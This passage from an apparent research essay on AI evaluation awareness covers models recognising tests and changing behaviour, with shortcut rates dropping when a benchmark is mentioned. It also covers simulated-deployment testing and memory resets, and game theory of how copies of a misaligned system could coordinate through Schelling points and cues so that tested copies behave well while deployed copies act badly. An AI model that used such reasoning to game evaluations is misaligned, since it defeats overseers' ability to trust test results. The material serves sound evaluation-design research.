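The absence of remarks about being tested is weaker evidence than their presence. Models that do not reason in text mention testing less than 1% of the time, but they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. The frequency of these remarks is therefore a lower bound on how often models recognize tests.

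The remarks can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a model whose reasoning about grading became so elaborate during training that researchers could not easily tell whether it believed it was in an alignment test. A model may also recognise such a test but misjudge what the test rewards. It might conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones. In the testing game, the system knows the evaluator's rule, so recognising a test always helps it, but a real model that gets the rule wrong may look worse in tests than it is in use.

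### Behaving differently in a test

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026) tried this on two Anthropic models in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

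An evaluator who saw only the lower figure would expect Fable 5.2 to take about a fifth as many shortcuts as it does when nobody mentions a benchmark. But the result comes from a few days' work on one chosen task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model outright that it was being tested, so the result is about how the model responds to a clue, not how often it finds one.

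Anthropic looks for the same effect in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

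cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was or in which direction it went. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test could count towards the 43%, and so could a model that takes a risk because it thinks nothing is real. The first kind of change makes a model look safer than it is, and the second makes it look more dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The card also cautions that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of its findings on evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation,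 and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents acting on the real internet, with real people. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence to the contrary. If a system cares only about its present task and thinks nothing in a simulation matters, keeping it uncertain about whether it is in one could make it behave worse in the real world.

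### Simulated deployment with GPT-5.2

Evaluators can make tests look more like real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The model under test then wrote the next reply, which went to an automated grader instead of the user. The model had no memory of writing any other reply.

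To find out whether a model would recognise a test, researchers compared three kinds of material from GPT-5.2: a sample of its real conversations, simulated conversations in which it wrote new replies in conversations it had originally held, and traditional tests of alignment and ability, some public and some private. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each record and classified it as real use or a test. Automated monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming.

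| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The 5.38% is the false-positive rate. Most of these errors seem to have involved users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. The monitors also flagged reasoning about tests as affecting the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment.

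These rates can be put into the testing game, although Williams and colleagues do not do so. As before, k is the probability of the most revealing clue in real use divided by its probability in a test. Suppose the only clue is how GPT-5.2 classifies each record. It classifies 94.6% of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1% of traditional tests, so k is at least 86. With R = 1, a misaligned system that relied on this classification would pass ten such tests at least 89% of the time, and would then take the bad action in about 95% of its real tasks. With simulated deployment, k is at most 2.6, and the system would pass ten tests less than once in 1,000 attempts.

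This comparison strongly favours simulated deployment, but similar rates do not prove that a model cannot tell the two kinds of conversation apart. The detector gave a yes-or-no answer for each record separately. A model that had learned what distinguishes a simulated reply from a real one might do better.

GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began. The older model's style may affect how real those conversations seem. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. The identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and rewriting more messages did not steadily reduce the effect.

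One result for a newer model is more reassuring. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4's continuations of GPT-5.2's conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would mention being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release, it did so in 2.2 of every 100,000.

Williams and colleagues developed the method mainly to forecast misbehaviour in general. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The worst forecast, for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. They trace most of the large errors to differences between their set-up and the one real users get, which they consider fixable.

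Good forecasts of ordinary faults are only indirect evidence about a strategic system. The calculator habit appears in tests because the model has no reason to hide it. A strategic system could misbehave only in situations that no recorded conversation contains. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will also probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Another problem is that outside evaluators lack recent private conversations. Forecasts based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. A model may also notice that the public conversations are old.

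### Whether forgetting can be enforced

Realistic tests are not enough if the system remembers taking them. Ordinary chat models forget by default, because their weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed during use. Each new conversation starts from the same state unless the developer supplies a record of earlier ones. Copies run in parallel need no erasing, because none of them took part in the others' runs. The evaluator only has to keep files, logs and counters from carrying information between runs.

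Personal agents are harder to reset, because much of their value comes from remembering. Taraz and colleagues explain that such an agent may use past conversations, existing commitments and privately expressed preferences to decide what its user would want. OpenAI now offers always-on agents, called dots, that run on GPT-6 Astra. If deployed agents have months of history and tested ones have none, an agent can treat an empty memory as evidence that it is being tested.

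An evaluator can invent a history, but models may recognize that it is invented. Taraz and colleagues built a fictional company in which agents read their users' old messages and calendars before negotiating who would work on which task. The agents often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

Evaluators can instead copy a working agent together with its memory, test the copy and then delete it. The copy has a genuine history, and the original never learns about the test. This requires the user's permission, and the copy must not be able to send real messages. Copying also changes the game, because an agent that remembers real work knows it has already passed its first tests. The evaluator can then threaten only to end deployment, not to withhold it. As with hidden monitoring, the threat works only if the agent has enough to lose from being withdrawn.

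Resetting an agent's memory doesn't change its weights, so the agent keeps whatever it learned about tests in training. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memorisation as one way a model can recognise a test, by recalling a well-known benchmark from its training data. This was probably not the main way in the GPT-5.2 study, because the model recognised private tests about as reliably as public ones, and the detector's reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Keeping test questions secret would therefore do little on its own to prevent recognition.

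Knowledge that helps a system tell one occasion from another can undermine the theory. Developers can accidentally provide it by training a new version on records of its predecessors' tests, which restores some of the memory that the resets removed. General knowledge about testing does not undermine the theory, since the system in Chen and colleagues' model already knows the number of tests and the deployment rule.

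Someone who does not control the machine may also want proof of deletion. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun propose using secure hardware for this, usually a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there. If that program erases its records when it finishes, an outsider can rely on the erasure without trusting the owner.

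An evaluator that runs the system on its own machines already controls the memory and gains little from this hardware. The hardware is more useful when a developer runs the system and an outside evaluator wants to be sure that no trace of a test reaches later copies. Its guarantee covers only what stays inside the sealed area, so the hardware cannot retract a message the system has already sent or delete a test transcript someone has saved for training.

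### Whether a simulation can ever match reality

One might object that keeping a system uncertain is impossible in principle. A simulation is smaller than the world it imitates, and the system's actions in it have no real effects, so there is always some difference to find. The problem looks worst for agents that watch a simulation of their own meeting, because a perfect copy of the meeting would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

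The random stopping rule in Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's recursive simulation prevents this regress. The levels can differ, as long as the agents are unsure whether their own meeting is real.

The same three authors' earlier paper on simulating other players does not require a perfect copy either. Under its assumptions, a difference matters only if the system notices it before acting and acts differently because of it. In a short test, the missing effects would appear only after the system had acted and the test had ended.

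A developer might try to prevent such a change by training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. According to cheema, Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. If the training worked, it would be harmless for a model to recognize a test. But an evaluator cannot assume that an untrusted model behaves consistently, and the experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests that training has not yet achieved this.

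The practical objection is stronger, especially for long tasks. When an agent edits a file or contacts a server, the result becomes an input to its next step. Williams and colleagues point out that evaluators often cannot reconstruct everything the agent's tools would have touched, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems risks the harm the evaluation is meant to predict.

Their partial solution is to have another language model make up each tool's response. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to network services. After that, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated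 continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that evaluators can imitate even complicated work, at least for a judge at the level of GPT-5.4. It also weakens Vojta and Tomáš's argument that convincing tests take too much effort to build, because copying a real setting is much easier than inventing one. But evaluators can copy only what someone has recorded. A more capable model will get tasks that no earlier model could do, and nobody has a record of an AI system being offered a real chance to cause a catastrophe. The practical objection still holds for those cases, where a misaligned system would also have the most to gain.

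### The welfare of systems that are run and reset

Even if evaluators can keep a system uncertain, it may be wrong to do so. The schemes involve running a system many times, sometimes in unpleasant situations, and then erasing its memory of what happened. This could matter morally if AI systems have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. Nobody knows whether current models do. At least one developer, Anthropic, treats the question as open. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on model welfare and draws on findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies the subject.

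How bad a reset would be depends on whether the copies are one subject or many. The game theory treats them as one forgetful player. If they are also one subject, a reset resembles the drug in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which removes a memory but leaves the person alive. If each run is a separate subject, a reset may be closer to a death, and the earlier resampling example would create and end ten million subjects. The theory cannot settle this, because it treats the copies as one player only to predict what they will do.

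Ordinary use raises the same problem on a larger scale, since chat services also start a new run for every conversation and discard it afterwards. If ending a run is wrong in itself, testing accounts for only a small part of that wrong. Staged distress and concealment are more specific to testing. A scenario that threatens or tempts a system might be as bad for it as a real threat or temptation, and the more convincing the scenario is, the worse it might be.

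The evaluator can disclose the number of tests and the deployment rule, and has to hide only whether the current task is a test.

When two schemes give similar protection, evaluators who give some weight to AI welfare have a reason to choose the one with fewer runs and less staged distress. Hidden monitoring creates no extra runs and erases nothing. Running a random number of tests leaves the system's memory intact, though it works best when the evaluator can commit to its rule. Simulated deployment needs many runs, but most repeat everyday conversations and involve no staged threats.

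## Coordination between copies through Schelling points

A copy that cannot tell a test from real use may still try to coordinate its choice with those of other copies. In the one-test game, a misaligned system gains only when the tested copy takes the good action and the deployed copy takes the bad one. So far, the copies could only try to achieve this by randomizing independently. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate better than chance. Copies of an AI system might be able to do the same.

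### Schelling's experiments

Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Any place and time would work as long as both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that players who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it.

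In some of Schelling's other puzzles, people's answers also matched more often than chance would predict. When two players had to name the same side of a coin, 31 of 44 people said heads, so a random pair of them would have agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order, 33 of 40 people wrote ABC. A random trio of them would all have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three randomly chosen orders would match about 3% of the time.

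Standard game theory does not predict these answers, because every matching set of choices is an equilibrium with the same payoff and the analysis ignores the names of the options. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which people nevertheless match, following 1994 experiments by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. The same answer may come to mind for both players. A player may instead choose what he thinks will come to the other's mind. Or he may look for a rule that picks out a single option, even one that comes to nobody's mind first. For example, someone whose first thought is 7 might choose 1 because it is the smallest positive whole number.

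Theorists disagree about the reasoning behind such choices. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player assumes that the others think fewer steps ahead and responds to what they would do. In Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning, each player asks what the whole group should do and then does their part. Team reasoning seems to fit copies better when they know they will all reason alike.

### Matching on one of ten labels

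Suppose two copies each pick one of ten labels and succeed only if they pick the same one. Ballestero and colleagues use the term "agreement rate" for the probability that two independent choices match. Multiplying the two players' probabilities for each label and adding up the products gives this rate. If both copies choose uniformly, it is 10 × 0.1² = 10%. Uniform choice is the only strategy that ignores what the labels are. It guarantees a 10% chance of a match however the other player chooses, and no strategy guarantees more.

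Now suppose that one label stands out. Each copy picks it with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine. The agreement rate is then

0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.64.

Prominence helps less as the group grows. Ten copies with these probabilities would all pick the prominent label only 11% of the time. The same label also has to stand out to everyone. If different labels stand out to two players, they match only 4% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

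Identical copies have an advantage in coordinating through Schelling points, because whatever stands out to one also stands out to the other. A system that chooses without randomness always matches its copy, even if no outsider would have guessed its choice.

### When only one copy should act

The same similarity is a handicap when the copies need to do different things. Identical copies with identical information have the same probability of each action, so they can differ only by chance. Take an abstract task in which each of T copies either acts or waits, and all of them succeed only if exactly one acts. If each acts with probability p, they succeed with probability

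T × p × (1 − p)^(T−1).

The slope of this expression is T(1 − p)^(T−2) × (1 − Tp), so the best common probability is p = 1/T. Copies that cannot randomise always fail, but copies that each act with probability 1/T succeed with probability (1 − 1/T)^(T−1). This is 50% for two copies and 39% for ten, and it falls towards about 37% as T grows. With ten copies, none act 35% of the time, and two or more act 26% of the time.

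A cue that singles out one copy raises the success rate to 100%, because that copy can act while the others wait. A cue that only narrows the group helps much less. If it separates five of the ten copies from the rest, those five can each act with probability 1/5, but they still succeed only 41% of the time. Narrowing the group to two copies raises the rate to 50%.

The cue has to differ between copies. If all ten see the same date, they still share one probability after seeing it, so the date does not help. A random number drawn separately for each copy does not help either, because it is no better than a coin the copy could toss itself. Giving each copy a different number from one to ten would solve the problem, because exactly one copy would hold number one.

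### Teams whose members follow one strategy

In economics, a team is a group whose members share one payoff. For games without absentmindedness, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* treats a team that cannot communicate during play as equivalent to a single forgetful player. A plan that the members coordinate beforehand corresponds to a mixed strategy, and separate random draws correspond to a behavioural strategy. Bridge partners can agree in advance to play different roles, but identical copies cannot use such an agreement unless each copy can tell which role it has.

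*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams in which some or all members must use the same strategy. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose whether to take one group home or another group to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. The best common strategy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average, a quarter less than the team could earn if the taxis used different strategies.

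Copies can do better with a simple plan than with a more rewarding one that requires separate roles, because they may fail to divide the roles correctly. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that receive a reward of 1 if they all take action a, and slightly more if exactly one takes action b while the other nine take action c. The best common strategy is for all of them to take a. The robots could manage the split at most 39% of the time, so it would need a reward about 2.6 times as large to be worth attempting.

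Emmons and colleagues prove that if a team shares a strategy and no small change made by all members together would improve it, then no member can improve the team's payoff by changing alone. The proof, like that of the earlier result about CDT with thirding, relies on the fact that a very small shift in probabilities almost never changes two actions at once. The converse is false. If both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is the worst shared strategy.

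A randomised common strategy can also be fragile. If one taxi starts to favour the trip home, the other does strictly better by driving to work, and the two can drift into separate roles. In randomly generated games with two to five players, Emmons and colleagues found that between 36% and 60% of the best common strategies they identified involved randomising and so had this weakness. Huck and Müller's fixed pairs of human drivers developed separate roles in a similar way. Copies with lasting memories might do the same, but copies that start afresh each time have no shared history from which to develop roles.

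### Where coordination can come from

Players can coordinate through a shared random signal as well as through prominence. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each player receives a signal from a common source and does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way, showing green to one driver and red to another.

The table compares the sources for two copies in the matching task and ten copies in the task where exactly one must act.

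| Source of coordination | Matching on one of ten labels | Exactly one of ten copies acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate random draws only | 10% | 39% |
| A label that each copy picks 80% of the time | 64% | 39% |
| One random signal that every copy sees | 100% | 39% |
| Signals that single out one copy | 10% | 100% |
| Treating one's own choice as evidence of the others' choices | 100% if the copies do not randomise | 39% |

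Observations that are correlated across tests can serve as signals even if nobody intended them to. Copies tested on the same afternoon may see the same date and software version, and could use either to choose the same label. A visible run number would differ for each copy and could let them take different roles.

A copy that follows EDT expects its twin to pick the same label it does, as long as neither randomises. It still needs some reason to settle on one label, though any fixed habit will do. Copies cannot use this reasoning to take different roles. When exactly one of ten copies should act, a copy that decided to act would have to expect the other nine to act too, so the best it can do is act with probability 1/10.

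Programs that can read each other's source code can check whether they are identical. According to Kovarik and colleagues, game theorists have studied this since the 1980s, using a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only if the other player's program is the same as its own. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to another. The players must agree on exactly the same program, because even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation.

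### A cue that says nothing about location

In the testing game, a misaligned system benefits when its copies act differently, so the main concern is cues that distinguish them. In the earlier resampling example with R = 3, the evaluator draws two answers and uses one only if the other is good. Without cues, the system's best expected payoff is about 0.56, and the evaluator uses a bad answer 23% of the time.

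In a variant of this game, one copy sees a blue screen and the other a green one, but the colours don't reveal which answer the evaluator will use. If the blue copy always takes the good action and the green copy always takes the bad one, the evaluator uses the bad answer half the time and catches it the other half. The system's payoff rises from 0.56 to 1.5.

For this to work, both copies must read the colours the same way, so they need a Schelling point. If half of all copies took blue as the colour for good behaviour and half took green, the cue would be useless. If each copy follows the expected reading 80% of the time, the payoff is 0.86, which is still better than with no cue.

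A signal that both copies see is less useful to the system. Like a random draw made before copying, it does not help the system against an evaluator with a fixed rule, but it can help against one who adapts.

### Language models in matching games

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, or for giving a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times in each condition, with no memory between runs.

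| Task | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people did. Much of that success required no strategy, since the copies agreed 58% of the time without trying to match. But the models also changed their answers when they had to match, choosing the number 1 79% of the time, compared with about 6% when any number would do.

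The comparison also favours the models in that two copies of a model are more like one person answering twice than like two strangers. Pairs of different models are the fairer comparison, and they also matched more often than people did.

The models were much worse at giving different answers, although they often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure. They knew enough valid answers to do better, since copies agreed only 12% of the time when the researchers asked them to list up to 100 and then pick one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy helped in both tasks, but changed the agreement rate by only about two percentage points. The experiment dates from November 2025, so it does not cover the latest models.

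People do better than language models when a Schelling point depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of open models was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly behind them on the Nottingham ones, where the models leaned towards options that were central in some way. When asked to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or outperformed people on both sets. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote longer and longer justifications and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as picking the first option in a shuffled list.

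A model also needs to recognise when no Schelling point exists. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a lamp for free, but the players have not agreed what it means. A right guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Having Bob guess from the lamp is better than removing the wall only if he reads the lamp correctly more than 75% of the time.

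Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the lamp to mean a cat and so coordinated with itself. GPT-5.2 took the lamp to mean a dog, and each model described its own reading as the natural one. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, and otherwise turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw. It evidently expected its copy to share its convention, but it had no consistent one.

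More recent models do much better when they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write and test a program that would play a cooperative game with a partner it had never met. On six layouts of a cooking game, paired programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218, while the older training methods in the main comparison never scored above 112. In a memory card game, programs paired in the same way scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well with each other. However, these programs can watch their partner and adapt during play, which isolated copies in a test cannot do.

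Success in these harmless games does not show that language models collude. The instructions give each model a goal and state that its partner shares it. To collude against an evaluator, copies would need a shared aim that conflicts with the evaluator's. They would also have to recognise, without being told, that they need to coordinate, and work out what the other copies expect. The games measure none of this, so a poor score is also not evidence that a model would never collude.

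### What the evaluator can change

An evaluator can stop copies from using labels to coordinate by shuffling the labels separately for each copy. A copy's favourite label is then equally likely to stand for any of the ten options, so two copies pick the same option 10% of the time whatever strategy they use. If all copies saw the same shuffle, they could still coordinate by picking the first option on the list.

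Shuffling works only if the options have no other recognisable features. A copy choosing between secure code and code with a vulnerability can tell them apart by reading them, whatever the evaluator calls them. Shuffling also doesn't stop copies from taking different roles.

Removing shared cues has a similar limit, because the evaluator cannot remove what the copies learned in training. Copies of one model often agree even when nothing in the prompt suggests an answer. Replacing one copy with a different model or raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, lowers the agreement rate. But Ballestero and colleagues found that higher temperatures also made the models better at giving different answers. In the testing game, the system benefits when its copies give different answers, so measures that reduce matching could make this more important problem worse.

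To stop copies from taking separate roles, the evaluator should give them identical contexts or make any differences independent. Suppose an evaluator writes ten versions of a task and uses each once. Exactly one copy sees each version, so the copies can use the versions to divide up roles. If the evaluator instead draws a version at random for every copy and allows repeats, the versions are no more useful to the copies than their own coin tosses. Using each version only once also breaks the full-support condition in Chen and colleagues' robustness theorem, because a used version cannot appear again.

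Varying the context may also fail to prevent matching. In the lamp game, Hayler and colleagues found that translating the instructions into German or replacing the lamp's on and off with red and blue changed what many models did, but not in a consistent direction. An alphabetical rule can reverse in translation, because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze". Chirra and colleagues gave every run a differently worded prompt, and the programs still worked well together. Different wording therefore does little to stop capable models from matching if they have time to work out what a partner is likely to do. It can also help a model tell tests from real use if the evaluator varies the wording only in tests.

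## Computing best strategies and the value of memory

When every task looks alike, a misaligned system chooses a single probability, γ, and the evaluator can find the system's best choice with a little calculus. Real tests cover several kinds of task, which the system can usually tell apart, so it chooses a separate probability for each kind. These choices interact because a bad action in any test can prevent the system from being deployed on any kind of task.

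Suppose the evaluator runs one test, which is equally likely to be a task of kind A or kind B, and deploys the system after a good result. The real task is also equally likely to be either kind. The bad action gains the system 1 on A and 9 on B, and the good action costs it 1 on both. If it takes the good action with probability a on A and b on B, its expected payoff is

(a + b)/2 × (10 − 2a − 10b)/2.

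The best choice is a = 1 and b = 0, so the system always behaves well on A and never on B. An evaluator who treated the two kinds as one, with an average gain of 5, would predict good behaviour 42% of the time on both.

With two kinds of task, an evaluator can try every pair of probabilities in steps of 0.01, which is about 10,000 pairs. The same step size gives about 10²⁰ combinations for ten kinds of task, so the evaluator needs a better method.

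### Every polynomial is a forgetful player's problem

A single player's expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, so finding the best strategy at the planning stage means choosing a probability distribution over actions at each information set to maximise that polynomial.

The converse also holds. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, show how to build a single-player game from any polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the construction with

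2x²y − 3xyz,

where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. Chance first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the player chooses left or right at information set x, again at x, and then at y. If it picks the second, the player chooses at x, y and z. A single right turn ends the game with a payoff of 0. Three left turns pay 4 in the first case and −6 in the second, which are the coefficients doubled to make up for the coin toss. If x, y and z are the probabilities of turning left, the expected payoff is exactly the polynomial above. The player does best to turn left at x and y and right at z, which is worth 2.

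In a game that encodes the term x²y, the player is absentminded because a single run passes through the decision point for x twice. Solving imperfect-recall games is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding the best plan in a game with imperfect recall is NP-hard. An efficient method for every such game would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found an efficient method.

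A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. It has many true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing three statements such as "x is true" or "y is false". The task is to choose values for the variables so that every clause has at least one true statement.

The puzzle can be turned into a game in which chance picks a clause at random and asks the player for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The player sees only the name of the current variable and forgets the earlier questions, so it must treat each variable the same way in every clause. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. If it does not randomise, its expected payoff is the share of clauses that its answers satisfy. The best plan therefore has an expected payoff of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

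In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues pointed out that even approximating the answer to within any fixed error below 1/8 is NP-hard, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The figure of 1/8 comes from the puzzles, where random answers satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a full solution from some in which barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can hold at once.

The player in this game is forgetful but not absentminded. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that with absentmindedness, the problem is NP-hard even for games with one information set and at most three moves, provided that the number of available actions can grow.

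### First-order optima

Because of this, most methods look only for a first-order optimum, which is a plan where no small change to the probabilities raises the payoff at a positive rate. The best plan is always a first-order optimum, but other plans can be too, including those at minor peaks and flat spots.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that in single-player games, these points are exactly the equilibria under CDT with thirding. A player wants to change its action at one visit exactly when a small shift in its strategy would raise the planned payoff, because of the link between slopes and single visits described earlier.

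A program can find such a point, to any reasonable precision, by repeatedly adjusting the strategy to increase the expected payoff. It can also check a candidate quickly by trying each action at each information set. Evidential reasoning is harder to analyse because, under EDT, a player who changes its action at an information set changes it for every visit to that set. Checking even one information set can therefore require maximising a polynomial.

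### Regret matching

Gradient descent, the standard uphill method (it goes downhill when the aim is to minimise), moves all the probabilities a short distance in the steepest direction, then adjusts them so that they are valid again. The user has to choose the step size. Regret matching, which has been central to superhuman poker programs, needs no step size. It keeps a running total for each action at each information set and repeats four steps:

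1. Calculate the slope of the payoff with respect to each action's probability.
2. Subtract the average slope at that information set, weighted by the current probabilities. The result is the regret for not having used the action more.
3. Add each regret to that action's running total.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. If no total is positive, keep the old probabilities.

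A variant called regret matching+ also resets negative totals to zero after each round. The one-test game with R = 1 shows how it works. If g and b are the probabilities of the good and the bad action, the payoff is gb − g², so the slopes are b − 2g for the good action and g for the bad one. Starting from a fair coin, the method gives:

| Round | Probability of the good action, γ | Slope for good | Slope for bad | New total for good | New total for bad |
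| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −1.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

The sixth value of γ is 0.249, already close to the best plan of 1/4. The first steps are large and overshoot, but later ones shrink as the totals grow.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) that regret matching+ always gets close to a first-order optimum. With suitable starting regret totals, the number of rounds it needs to reach precision ε grows no faster than 1/ε⁴. The original regret matching algorithm can take exponentially many rounds, because a player doesn't retry an action with a large negative total until that total rises above zero.

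### The 2026 benchmark

Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems to compare such methods. Twenty are simulated tests of an AI system, in which the evaluator follows a fixed rule, the system may face several kinds of task, and deployment can last several rounds. In another 23, an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. The other 18 are random games.

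The benchmark compares gradient descent and two of its variants with four versions of regret matching. It also includes Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. Each run had a limit of four hours, or twelve for the three largest search problems. Each first-order method was run from twelve random starting strategies, and the reported results are the medians of those runs. For gradient descent, the results use the best of four step sizes.

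| Nodes in the simulated test | Gurobi | Gradient descent | Regret matching+ | Payoff found by both first-order methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 min | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 6.25 |
| 66,000 | 1 h 31 min | 6 s | 4 s | 6.94 |
| 540,000 | Unfinished, best 6.41 | 48 s | 19 s | 8.54 |
| 1 million | Unfinished, best 4.14 | 5 min 33 s | 2 min 34 s | 4.77 |
| 4 million | Unfinished, no strategy | 45 min | 7 min | 14.01 |

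Gurobi finished only 17 of the 61 problems. On 70% of the problems, regret matching+ matched the best payoff that any method found, compared with 44% for gradient descent. On a random game with 23 million nodes, regret matching+ took 23 minutes, while gradient descent took more than three and a half hours.

In the cases that Tewolde and colleagues highlight, the first-order methods found the optimum whenever Gurobi established it. In the full results, they matched Gurobi on all 14 of the simulated tests and search problems that it finished, but not on the random games. On one random game with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi proved that the best plan was worth 1.00, while the median run of regret matching stopped at 0.93.

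The failures can be much worse. Tewolde and colleagues construct the payoff

(xᵏ − ε)² / ε

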